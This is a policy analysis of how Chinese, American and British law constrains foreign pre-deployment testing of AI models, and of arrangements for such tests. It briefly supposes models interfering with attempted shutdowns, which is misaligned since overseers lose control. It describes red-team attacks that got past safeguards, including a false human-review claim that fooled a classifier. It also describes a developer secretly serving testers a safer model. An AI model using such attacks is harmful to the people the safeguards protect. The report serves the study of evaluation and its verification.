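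Under the same rules, a developer may still be unable to tell whether its data is secret, because the official lists of secret matters can themselves be secret. Harmless data can also become secret when combined. If a combined set is precise or large enough to affect national security but appears on no list, the organisation that holds it must first protect it and then ask the responsible central body whether it is secret. An inventory of training data might raise this problem if it showed which power companies and local governments had supplied records.

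A developer that works for the army or a ministry may hold state secrets. It may not mail them abroad at all, and it needs official approval to carry or transmit them out of China. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* explains that the 2024 law mainly affects government agencies and companies with access to state secrets, but that multinational companies dealing with them must consider it too. A foreign institute would find it much easier to work with a developer that has no such customers.

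The law also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", information from their official duties that is not a state secret but would do some harm if it leaked, and leaves the details to separate rules. The commentator Geotechnopolit argues in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that this duty falls on officials and that the United States has a similar category, Controlled Unclassified Information. That argument seems right for papers the developer wrote. It is less reassuring for a regulator's written comments on the developer's security assessment, which an evaluator would like to read but an official might well consider a work secret.

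If it is unclear whether a document is secret, the developer could ask the provincial secrecy bureau before sharing it. Under Article 25 of the law, the national or provincial bureau decides such cases, but the article sets no deadline. Asking would also tell the government about the test, and a cautious official has little to gain by approving the request.

### Querying the model

The Data Security Law covers any record of information, including the institute's prompts and the model's answers. Under Article 31, special rules apply to important data that leaves the country (DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021), but the law doesn't require approval for every transfer. Article 24 is broader. It provides for a national security review of any data handling that "may affect" national security, and the decision is final.

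Reviews of this kind can begin after the activity in question has taken place. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi, two days after its shares began trading in New York. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan. Didi held records on hundreds of millions of people, and a model test would not involve data of that kind. But there had been no formal prohibition on Didi's listing, and other companies noticed what happened to it.

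The test could also export personal information. Evaluators try to make a model repeat memorised training data. If an answer sent to London contains a real person's telephone number, the developer has provided personal information abroad. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a company that does this generally has to pass an official security assessment, obtain a certification, or sign a standard contract with the recipient and file it.

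In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration eased these requirements considerably:

- A company does not have to seek an assessment for important data unless the authorities have notified it or publicly announced that the data is important.
- Data from academic cooperation is exempt if it contains no personal information or important data.
- Ordinary personal information is exempt if the company has sent abroad the details of fewer than 100,000 people since 1 January of that year.
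- Sensitive information, such as health records, needs a contract or certification for fewer than 10,000 people and an official assessment above that.

The imagined test of 130,000 exchanges would stay well within the exemption for ordinary information. Even if one answer in 100 revealed a different person's telephone number, only 1,300 people would be affected. The developer would have to add its other transfers that year to the total. It would also still need a lawful basis for sharing the telephone numbers, because the exemption removes only the transfer procedures. A single medical record would require a contract or certification. The developer could avoid these difficulties by running the memorisation tests on its own servers and sending London only the number of leaks.

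An official assessment would take too long for most tests before release, because the Cyberspace Administration has 45 working days, or nine weeks, to complete one after it accepts an application. Operators of critical information infrastructure, which may include large cloud companies, don't get the 100,000-person exemption. The Data Security Law refers them to the Cybersecurity Law. China amended that law in October 2025, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates it.

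### Keeping logs and answering foreign regulators

Both sides will want a record of the test. The institute can keep its copy in London if the developer lawfully sent the contents there. Even then, under both the Data Security Law and the 2025 network data regulations, people who handle data abroad can be liable if they harm China's national security. China would have trouble enforcing this against a British institute, but it could act against the developer.

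The developer's copy is a problem for the British side because Chinese police and state security officers can obtain data from a company to protect national security or investigate a crime. They must first go through an internal approval procedure, and the company must cooperate. An institute should therefore assume that the Chinese government could read any sensitive questions about biological weapons that it sends to Hangzhou.

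Article 36 of the Data Security Law prohibits companies in China from giving data stored in the mainland to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. The maximum fine is 1 million yuan, or 5 million if the consequences are serious. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) lists the article among China's blocking statutes, laws that stop companies from complying with certain foreign demands. *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), by the law firm Jones Day, considers whether Article 36 covers evidence that private parties collect for foreign lawsuits.

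The British institute cannot fine or prosecute anyone, so it hardly counts as a law-enforcement body. CAISI has no such powers either, but it belongs to the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which punishes companies that break export rules, and a Chinese official might not distinguish between the two. A demand from the European Union's AI Office would be the clearest problem because it can lead to a fine. The Chinese word for law enforcement, *zhifa*, commonly includes the work of administrative regulators, so the developer would probably need Beijing's approval before handing over stored documents.

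Article 36 doesn't clearly prevent the British institute from later giving its own copy to an enforcement agency, because that copy is in London. A developer worried about this would have to prohibit it in the testing agreement.

### Software flaws found during a test

The strictest restriction is in China's software vulnerability rules, which since September 2021 have prohibited people from giving undisclosed flaws to "overseas organizations or individuals other than network product providers", as The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* translates the clause. According to the law firm Han Kun, the rules cover hardware and software providers, network operators, and anyone who finds, collects or publishes flaws.

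Suppose the institute asks the model to examine a widely used web browser, and the model finds an unreported flaw. The developer may tell the browser's maker, even an American one. But if the developer's server sends the details to the institute in London, the developer has arguably broken the rule, because the institute did not make the browser. The developer could reply that the model found the flaw at the institute's request. The same thing could happen with any foreign customer after release, and the authorities don't appear to have punished a developer for it. But an agreement to switch off the safeguards and search for flaws would look much more deliberate.

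The institute can avoid most of the risk by testing the model on flaws that are already public, or on programs its own staff wrote with deliberate flaws, which would make the institute the product's provider. If the model found a new flaw in another company's software, the developer could report it to that company and tell the institute only that the model had found one.

It is much less clear whether the rules cover faults in the model itself. A flaw in the server software that runs the model would count, since that software is an ordinary network product. A jailbreak is harder to classify because, although it gets past a protection as a software attack does, it exploits how the model responds to language, and there may be no faulty code to repair. The rules predate today's chatbots, and the industry ministry doesn't appear to have said whether they apply to jailbreaks.

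If a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, a Chinese employee who finds one can't describe it to the British institute before it becomes public. A jailbreak that the institute found itself would be easier to discuss, because the information would be entering China. But the developer would then have to report it to the ministry within two days, so the institute's findings would reach the Chinese state almost as soon as they reached the developer. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, such a report includes the product's version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do, and the ministry's database passes the information to two other national cybersecurity centres.

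Companies have reason to interpret these rules cautiously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation about a very serious flaw in Log4j, a logging program that Apache maintains. The rules allow reporting a flaw to the product's provider, and this report protected computers all over the world. The industry ministry still suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, a mild penalty, because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

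### Interviewing staff

An evaluator may want to ask the developer's engineers how they tested the model or what went wrong during training. China regulates investigations on behalf of foreigners separately, under the National Bureau of Statistics' *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004). Foreign organisations may not carry out market or social investigations in China themselves and must use a licensed Chinese firm. Each social investigation also needs its own approval. The application must include the questionnaire or interview outline, and the bureau or its provincial counterpart has 20 working days to decide, plus a possible ten more.

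A market investigation collects information on the market performance and prospects of goods and services. A social investigation collects other "social information", and the measures list interviews among its methods. A survey asking Chinese users how a chatbot had harmed them would clearly be covered. A conversation with three engineers about a training fault doesn't seem to be either kind, but the measures contain no exemption for technical interviews. The institute would be wise to ask only about the model and not about customers or sales. If the two governments agreed on the test as a joint project, Article 36 of the measures would place any investigation under separate state rules.

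The Counter-Espionage Law is the greater worry. Since July 2023 its definition of espionage has included stealing, "spying out", or illegally buying or providing any document or data "related to national security or interests", even if it is not a state secret (National People's Congress, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that almost any document could qualify and that academics and researchers were at risk. Crowell & Moring's *China's Revised Counterespionage Law and Recent Actions Highlight Challenges for U.S. Companies* similarly warned about traditional business activities.

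These warnings give too little weight to how the information is obtained or provided. An institute that receives test results from a willing developer under a contract hasn't stolen them or spied them out. The developer provides them illegally only if another rule prohibits it, so the answer depends on secrecy, data and export law. Interviews are riskier because follow-up questions can stray. An evaluator who keeps asking about the army's use of the model may be "spying out" information.

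Who sends the evaluator matters even more than what the evaluator asks. The definition of espionage separately covers anyone who accepts a task from an "espionage organization or its agent", even if the information involved isn't sensitive. If an NSA employee wrote part of a CAISI test plan, a Chinese engineer who helped carry it out might be accepting such a task. The British institute has a weaker form of the same problem, because the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board of the task force it grew out of. A purely civilian team with its own test plan would be much safer for everyone involved in Hangzhou.

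Moving the interview outside mainland China may not help, because employees with access to state secrets need permission to leave the country. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* warns that Hong Kong has become a less attractive place to take testimony from people based in China, particularly about industries that Beijing considers important.

### Enforcement against foreign firms and their staff

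In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. They had released all five by March 2025. In the summer of 2023 the city's statistics bureau ordered the firm to pay about $1.5 million, half of it confiscated earnings, for conducting 37 investigations without approval. The 2004 measures provide for fines of at most 30,000 yuan, but the State Council had authorised far larger ones in 2017. The bureau's approval guidance relies on both texts.

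Police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of Bain, an American consultancy, in April 2023. In May, officers searched several offices of Capvision, a consultancy headquartered in Shanghai and New York that arranges paid conversations between clients and industry experts. State television accused the company of helping foreign clients obtain sensitive information, and reported that a court had sentenced one expert, a researcher at a state-owned company, to six years in prison.

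These firms' work was quite different from model testing. Mintz looked into companies that had not asked for it, and Capvision's clients paid insiders who might not have had their employers' permission to talk. A developer that invites an institute to test its model, by contrast, knows what the institute is doing and can end the test at any time. The cases do resemble testing in that the clients were foreign, some allegedly had links to foreign governments, and the questions concerned industries the state considers strategic. An evaluator who paid a former employee to describe the developer's training methods would be doing something very close to what the authorities accused Capvision of.

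The case of Xue Feng, an American geologist, is more troubling because the material was classified after the event. He arranged for his employer, the consultancy IHS, to buy a database of Chinese oil wells. According to his defence, nobody had classified the database at the time. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison.

Under current law, the authorities can still decide that information was secret after someone has shared it. In a suspected leak or espionage case, investigators ask the national or provincial secrecy bureau for that decision. The 2025 ban on classifying trade secrets and public information should help a defendant, but an unreleased model is not public, and the bureau could decide that a particular training method was more than a trade secret.

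The developer's employees face most of the risk. Under penalties set by the National People's Congress, espionage that falls short of a crime can bring an individual 15 days in detention and a company a fine of 500,000 yuan or more. State security officers can also recommend that regulators revoke the company's licences. A foreign evaluator can face deportation and a ten-year ban on returning. Because the developer can avoid these risks by declining the test, its lawyers may advise against it even if they think it is legal.

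### The government's reply

Chinese officials say that companies that obey the law have nothing to fear, and they can cite provisions that support this. The Data Security Law commits the state to international exchange and to the "secure and free flow of data across borders", and the Counter-Espionage Law forbids officers to exceed their powers or infringe on lawful rights. A person punished under that law can usually ask for a review and then go to court, although a decision to deport a foreigner is final. The head of the secrecy bureau also stresses, in an interview translated by Geotechnopolit, that classification must be necessary and reasonable.

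Geotechnopolit adds that every country updates its security laws and that written laws are better than policies that can change on a whim. The June letter to Anthropic somewhat supports this argument. But Geotechnopolit concedes that work secrets have created a more ambiguous area and that foreign businesses' concerns are valid. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) is more critical, saying that the law's unchanged, ambiguous definition of state secrets leaves the government discretion over whom to prosecute.

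The reply is convincing on data transfers, because the 2024 changes set numerical thresholds and companies no longer have to guess which data counts as "important". Secrecy and espionage law have had no comparable change, so a developer must still predict how an official will later characterize a document.

### Publishing the results

The institute can probably publish the model's scores, with the developer's consent, without breaking any of these laws. It needs to be more careful with details of flaws, because the vulnerability rules prohibit publishing a flaw before the provider has had a reasonable chance to repair it, unless the ministry agrees. The rules also prohibit publishing tools that exploit flaws, and they forbid exaggerating a flaw's risks. If jailbreaks counted as vulnerabilities, a developer unhappy with a report could complain that the institute had exaggerated the danger.

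British staff who publish from London are largely beyond the reach of these rules, but they may want to visit China again. The state security ministry can have a foreigner refused entry if it thinks they may endanger national security. A developer could reduce the risk for both sides by reviewing the report for secrets before publication, as long as the agreement prevented the developer from removing criticism.

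The table sorts the steps under the laws in force in early December 2026. It leaves aside the export rules.

| Step | Status | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the developer's own unmarked papers | Usually permitted | Whether they contain state secrets |
| Receiving state secrets | Needs approval | The secrecy rules for foreigners |
| Receiving a regulator's comments | Unclear | Whether they are work secrets |
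| Sending prompts and receiving ordinary answers | Permitted | No personal or important data in the answers |
| Receiving health records that the model memorised | Needs a contract, certification or assessment | The number of people |
| Keeping logs in London | Permitted | Whether the contents left China lawfully |
| Giving mainland data to a foreign enforcement body | Needs approval | Article 36 of the Data Security Law |
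| Questioning engineers about the model | Unclear | The questions and who sent the evaluator |
| Surveying Chinese users directly | Forbidden | A licensed Chinese firm must do it, usually with approval |
| Taking home an unknown flaw in another company's software | Forbidden if the developer supplies it | Only the product's provider may receive it abroad |
| Taking home a new jailbreak | Unclear | Whether it counts as a vulnerability |
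| Publishing scores | Probably permitted | The developer's consent and a check for secrets |
| Publishing working attack code | Forbidden | The vulnerability rules |

The government could clarify the legal status of some steps without passing new legislation. The commerce ministry told reporters in October that API use is not a technology export, and the industry ministry could similarly state whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. The espionage risk is harder to remove this way, because an official's general assurance would not bind state security officers who later took an interest in a particular engineer.

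## Arrangements that let a foreign tester work on the model

Britain has already tested foreign companies' unreleased models with the agreement of those companies and their government, which is much of what a Chinese or American institute would want to do in the other's country. Its work with the American institute, which began with two joint tests in late 2024, shows what such access can include and how quickly a developer can act on the findings. But some of the arrangement depends on the two governments being allies.

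### The British and American precedent

The first joint test covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. The US and British AI safety institutes, as they were then called, had access to the model for what they describe only as a limited period. Each ran its own tests of biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, and Anthropic got the findings before the release. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most cases. The British institute's own jailbreaks also routinely worked. The British institute chose not to publish its biology results, so working together did not require the institutes to make all their findings public.

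The second test covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version that lacked some of the final safeguards and often made mistakes when using software tools. Staff adjusted their prompts, added simple ways to recover from errors, and ran the full set of tests twice. The model solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges within ten tries each, against 35% for the best comparison model. Experts from the NSA and CISA read the records of these tests. A Chinese developer could hardly let the NSA read such records of its own model, given how China's espionage law treats work for foreign intelligence agencies.

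In 2025 the access became much deeper. From May until the release of GPT-5 in August, the British institute attacked OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company provided:

- prototypes of protections it had not yet released
- versions of the models with some of their safeguards removed
- its internal policy on biological misuse
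- the written reasoning of the models that watch for misuse

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened its protections and the institute tried again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI similar access, including live scores from its classifiers, which let testers see whether an attack was getting closer to working. The testers found that an early classifier missed harmful content if the prompt falsely claimed that a human had reviewed it. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned its protections instead of patching them (*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025).

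A Chinese institute might get access similar to what testers had in 2024, when they mainly needed accounts and technical help. It is much less likely to get the access they had in 2025, which included a list of a filter's known weaknesses, because that list would also help someone get past the filter. Even Britain's access proved unreliable in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

### Remote queries with written permission

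The simplest arrangement between rivals is a temporary account on the developer's own servers. The developer controls the machine and decides whether to turn off the safeguards. The tester sees the model's answers and perhaps its reasoning. The weights can't leak this way, but a tester could use the answers to copy a narrow skill, or tell a competitor how good the model is and when it will come out. The tester also takes a risk, because its questions end up in the developer's logs, where the developer's government may be able to get them.

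An American developer could apply to the Commerce Department for a licence that names the institute, its staff, the account, and the dates and subjects of the test. The nearest precedent is the department's second letter to Anthropic in June 2026, which exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement. The department can therefore give permission to particular users of a model.

The other option is to ask the department for a written opinion that the queries are a service and need no licence. Developers would probably prefer this, because applying for a licence comes close to conceding that queries are exports, including those from their millions of foreign customers. But the department might answer that queries do need a licence.

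A Chinese developer would want the commerce ministry to confirm in writing that its exclusion of APIs covers a private account on an unreleased model with the safeguards off, not just ordinary customer services.

Neither document would fully protect a test. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that no American agency clearly owns model evaluation or release decisions, so the White House could still object to a test that the Commerce Department had approved. In China, the state planning agency can step in when a case involves strategic technology or national security, even if the commerce ministry is handling it. A developer would therefore want the assurance to come from the two governments' talks on AI, with every interested agency informed.

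A request for answers to a fixed number of questions would be easier to approve than one for "access". Chinese researchers have argued that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system, and the Asia Society warns that Washington can easily read this argument as pressure to share American technology.

A tester who can only query the model could conclude that it has certain dangerous abilities and that its refusals fail against certain attacks, but not that it is safe, because prompts often miss abilities that fine-tuning would bring out.

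### A supervised visit

A visit could let testers see more without the developer sending anything abroad. Two or three testers would work at the developer's offices, on its computers, with an escort. They could read the model's full reasoning, measure its internal activity, fine-tune a copy that stays in the building, and ask engineers about odd results. They would take home their conclusions and some agreed notes.

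The American government and Anthropic have done something similar under much stricter security. Since April 2024, according to the Asia Society, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. This allowed the government to use secret questions, and it and Anthropic later developed a filter for nuclear risks together. But the testers and the company were from the same country. Rival countries would have to test in a facility that one of them controlled, and the other would reveal its questions by using them there.

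The escort can stop a visitor from copying files but not from remembering a training method, so the developer should keep design documents out of the room unless the test requires them. This also reduces the risk of a deemed export under American law. Without such documents, the visit would be legally much like typing queries in California, though the June 2026 letter required a licence for that too when the user was foreign. The visitors would also need American visas, and any who work with state secrets at home would need permission to leave China.

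A British team's visit to Hangzhou would probably need neither an export licence under the October draft nor registration under Announcement No. 48, as long as no technology left China. But the developer would also have to check the Export Control Law, which covers dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). Han Kun explains that China controls technology exports under this law separately from the catalogue. The law can apply when a Chinese company provides a controlled item to a foreigner, even if nothing crosses the border. The October draft amends only the catalogue, so the Export Control Law should matter only if a technology shown to the visitors is on the dual-use list.

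Visiting testers could draw stronger conclusions than they could from remote queries. They might find by fine-tuning a model, for instance, that it still has biological knowledge its developer tried to remove. But a visit would expose them to China's espionage laws, and few institutes would send staff without an agreement between the two governments that named the visitors and described what they would do.

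### A model hosted in a third country

The developer could instead put the model on a server in a country that both governments can accept. Singapore is an obvious candidate because it has an AI safety institute and both American and Chinese companies operate there.

If the developer ran the server, this would differ little from remote access. It would be more useful for a neutral body, such as Singapore's institute, to control the machine. The host could load the weights, keep the log and make sure that nobody replaced the model halfway through. It could also let the tester fine-tune the model or read its internal activity without giving the tester a copy. But the developer would have to trust the host with a complete copy of its unreleased model.

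An American developer could apparently send the weights to Singapore without a licence, but showing source code to a Chinese tester there could count as a re-export to China.

The American chip rule of November 2026 adds another difficulty, because the server would probably use advanced American chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and a test in Singapore would look much like that.

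Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass the chips on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. In every country, a licence is required for chips in data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres count together if their owner has linked them to share work. The rule also covers a data centre that later exceeds the threshold by changing how it uses its chips.

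A test would use only a small part of that allowance. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters could run on four servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, which together use about 4% of the allowance. The host's other customers matter more, since a data centre that already serves large Chinese companies could exceed the allowance before the test begins.

An American developer could avoid most of these difficulties by using an American cloud company's existing chips in Singapore, after checking how much that company supplies to Chinese customers there. A Chinese developer has a harder problem because the two countries' rules conflict. Beijing's draft rules would grant automatic licences for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, and for some uses of restricted models on a company's own cloud, but the American rule makes it harder to equip such a computing centre in Singapore.

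The Chinese developer could instead rent 32 chips from an American cloud company. Washington would find this easier to accept than the Chinese computing centre because it is simpler under the American rule. Beijing would prefer the Chinese centre, since renting from the American company would put the weights on that company's machines. Beijing might not accept those machines as the developer's own cloud, and the developer might then have to apply for an ordinary licence.

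A host in Switzerland would avoid the new licence for shipping chips to Singapore, though the limit on serving Chinese companies applies everywhere. The host's government would also want Washington's approval in writing, because the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it could respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. According to the Asia Society, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also likely to have an important role in managing the AI talks with China, so he could raise an exemption for safety testing there. But the rule is now itself in dispute. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November.

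### Two requests side by side

In a constructed example, a testing institute in Beijing asks an American developer for two weeks of queries to an unreleased model. At the same time, the British institute asks the developer in Hangzhou for the same access to its closed model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Both institutes write 12 weeks before the planned release, and both models will be finished at the end of the fifth week. The example assumes that the Beijing institute builds no models and is not on the Entity List. It also assumes that China's draft catalogue has taken effect unchanged, which puts the Hangzhou model in the restricted class.

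| Step | Beijing institute, American model | British institute, Hangzhou model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's agreement | An exception to any policy against Chinese users | A private account with a testing contract |
| Check on the tester | The Entity List and the institute's owners | Any links to intelligence agencies |
| Written assurance | BIS opinion, due in 30 days | Commerce ministry's confirmation, with no known deadline |
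| If officials require a licence | Up to 90 days | 45 working days, plus time to agree the contract |
| Host government's own tests | Up to 30 days, voluntary | None in the draft |
| Tester's home country | No state secrets or important data in the questions | No questions that Britain must keep from China |
| Test, if no licence is needed | Weeks 10 to 12 | Weeks 6 and 7 |
| Time left for repairs | Five days | Five weeks |

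If everything goes well under the American timetable, BIS gives its opinion before the model is finished, American agencies then use their 30 days, and the Beijing institute finishes only five days before the release. If the developer instead applies for a licence on the first day, the answer could come six days after the release. If it asks for an opinion first and then learns that it needs a licence, the answer could come 36 days after.

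The Hangzhou developer has more time. Even if the test needed a licence, the British institute could run it in weeks 10 and 11, provided the ministry kept to its deadlines and the two sides had their contract ready. That would leave one week for repairs. This estimate may be too optimistic about the Chinese procedure, because nobody has seen how the ministry would treat such an application. If the ministry didn't answer the developer's question about the account, the developer would probably refuse the test.

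The Beijing institute's most likely obstacle is the White House, which objected in September 2026 when Britain tested models before American agencies had finished. The institute could improve its chances by leaving out hacking. Removing the 75,000 exchanges for hacking tasks from the earlier imagined test would reduce the total from 130,000 to 55,000, or about 4,000 a day. The Asia Society also suggests that biological, nuclear and radiological risks may be the easiest place for China and the United States to start technical work, since neither wants other countries or groups to get these abilities, whereas American complaints about Chinese hacking make computer security much more sensitive.

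Without the hacking tasks, the institute might report that the model answered biology questions better than trained biologists, or that a particular jailbreak worked. But it could not say whether the model could attack Chinese networks, which Beijing would surely also want to know. The British institute might be able to include hacking tasks and avoid China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities by using software that its own staff had written with flaws in it.

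### Is the tested model the released one?

A developer could fool a foreign tester by providing a safer model than the one planned for release. This is easy with remote access, because a server can send the tester's prompts to one model and customers' prompts to another. Escorts and contracts don't prevent this, and a tester visiting the developer's offices would see only what appeared on the screen.

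Honest developers also change their models after testing begins. The institutes warned that their results for o1 might not apply to an updated version, and OpenAI sent SecureBio new versions of GPT-6.2 Astra during testing. A difference between the tested model and the released one therefore doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

The objection applies much more strongly to good results than to bad ones. A developer has little reason to show a foreign government a model more dangerous than the real one, so a tester that finds a serious fault can usually take the finding seriously. If the tester finds nothing, it needs evidence that it tested the right model.

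The developer can give the tester some assurance that the model it tests is the one later released. Before the test, the developer computes a fingerprint of the weights and gives it to the tester. The fingerprint is a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. If the developer later publishes the weights, the tester can download them, compute the code again and check that the two match. This suits the many Chinese developers that publish their models. The developer has to publish the same file, though, because a compressed copy of the same model would have a different fingerprint.

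A matching fingerprint shows that the developer had those weights before the test, but not that the tester's account was using them. To check this, the tester can give the downloaded model the same prompts and calculate, word by word, how likely that model was to produce each saved answer. If the answers came from a noticeably different model, they will be less likely than the downloaded model's own answers usually are. A neutral host in a third country could confirm sooner which weights the account was using by computing the fingerprint itself and loading the model from the same file.

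A closed model is harder to check because the tester can't download it. The tester could buy an ordinary account after the launch and repeat part of the test with new tasks of the same difficulty. Suppose the model solved 60% of 500 tasks before its release. On another 500 tasks, an unchanged model would usually score within about six points of that, so a score of 75% would suggest the model had changed. But a small change could go unnoticed, and the filters on a public account could lower the score. The Beijing institute might not be able to buy an account at all.

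Someone with access to the developer's servers would then have to confirm that the released model has the same fingerprint as the tested one. The outside auditors that six American companies have agreed to hire could do this without showing the weights to the foreign institute. The institute would have to trust an auditor that the developer pays, but a later leak or investigation could expose a false confirmation and damage the auditor's reputation. The confirmation would apply only until the developer updated the model, so the testing agreement should also require the developer to tell the institute about each update.

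## Arrangements that send tests or results across the border instead

A foreign institute that can't get an account on an unreleased model could send its test questions to someone who has one, most likely the government institute in the developer's own country. Two rival governments could also run the same test on their own models and compare results. Or they could share summaries of what they find, or only warn each other about serious findings. None of these arrangements gives foreigners access to a model, so they avoid most of the export and espionage problems of direct access, but each side has to take more of the other's reports on trust.

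### A foreign test run by the home institute

Suppose the Beijing institute from the earlier example wants to know how often an unreleased American model lies to its users. It writes 2,000 tasks with instructions for scoring the answers and sends them to CAISI, which runs the tasks on the model and returns the scores. The developer deals only with CAISI, which it already knows. The Beijing institute gets an answer to a question that American testers might never have asked.

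The institute has to trust that CAISI tested the model the developer plans to release, set it up properly, and reported the true score. To let it check a little of this, CAISI could send a fingerprint of all 2,000 records, which would no longer match if anyone altered a record afterwards. The institute would then pick 50 records at random and ask to see them in full. If CAISI had mismarked one task in ten, the chance that all 50 would be marked correctly is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The check would expose careless or dishonest marking, but not records that came from a different, better-behaved model.

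If the Beijing institute sent its tasks to CAISI, it would also need new ones for every model. CAISI would normally send the prompts to the developer's servers, where they would stay in the logs, and the developer could train its next model to pass them.

When an institute sends a test abroad instead of receiving the model, export law applies to the test. An American institute could send a test to most Chinese recipients without a licence if no control list covers the test's contents, but it would need a licence to send unpublished tasks to a body on the Entity List. The scores returned contain no weights or code. A Chinese developer that gave CAISI its stored records might fall under the ban on giving data to foreign enforcement bodies, though sending only a score is much less likely to raise this problem.

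### The same test on both sides

In a parallel test, each country's institute runs the same agreed test on its own country's models. The results can show whether models from both countries share a fault. If American and Chinese models each interfere with attempted shutdowns in a tenth of trials, the cause is probably not one company's training.

Two institutes can get different scores from the same model, so they would first have to compare their methods on one that both can download, such as Kimi K3. If each draws its own 1,000 tasks from a common pool and the model solves about 60% of them, the two scores will usually differ by no more than about four points by chance. A gap of ten points would mean that the institutes are testing differently, perhaps because one allows more attempts or accepts partly correct answers, and they could fix this before testing anything in private.

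They also need tasks that no developer has seen. The institutes could publish a program that writes tasks from a starting number, and settle the number only once the models are final:

1. Each developer provides a fingerprint of its model's weights.
2. Each institute picks a long random number and sends the other a fingerprint of it.
3. The institutes reveal their numbers, check them against the fingerprints, and add them.
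4. The program turns the total into the tasks for both tests.

Each institute commits to its number before seeing the other's, so neither can steer the total. Publishing the program would also generally take it outside the American export rules. Developers could still practise on other tasks from the same program, so the program would have to produce varied tasks.

Each government would still report on its own country's models, and it might understate their hacking ability to hide it or exaggerate it to impress the other side.

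### What the institutes' network has tried

The closest working examples come from a network of government AI institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them and took part in none of the first three joint exercises. (The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.)

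American, British and Singaporean experts led a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a given text. They were equally interested in the scores and in how small differences in method changed them.

In early 2025 members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An AI model marked the answers, and people reviewed them. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the AI marker was more reliable in some languages than in others. Translators had to adapt prompts to local culture, because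 a literal translation could miss the point of the test.

A third exercise, later in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The tests used tasks from public benchmarks and again focused on methodological problems.

The network's members are mostly friendly governments, and they were testing models that others could also try. Nobody had to take another country's word about a secret model, which is the hard part for rivals. Even so, members disagreed over translation and scoring in ways that would have looked like bad faith between the United States and China. Because members have already tested in Mandarin, a Chinese institute could repeat those tests and compare its scores with theirs.

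### Summaries and warnings

A government could also share only its conclusions. A one-page summary might state the subjects tested, whether the filters were on, how long the testers had, and what they concluded. The recipient would learn what the other government considers dangerous but could not check how it measured anything.

Even a page like this might need permission from several agencies. Asia Society reports that American officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its evaluations while agencies implemented the new executive order. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, so the pause was short or partial. But if officials outside CAISI decide when it may publish findings about a Chinese model, they would surely want to approve any findings about an American model that it sent to Beijing.

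A warning contains even less information. One side tells the other that a model has done something dangerous, or has an ability that both should prepare for. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the July attack on Hugging Face involved a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American military operation, and a quick warning could have prevented a dangerous response. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI took days or longer to notice the attack.

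| Arrangement | What crosses the border | What the recipient must take on trust | Law that still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home institute runs a foreign test | Tasks one way, scores the other | The right model, a proper set-up and an honest score | Export and secrecy rules on the tasks |
| Parallel tests | A shared test and two sets of scores | Each side's report on its own models | The same, unless the test is public |
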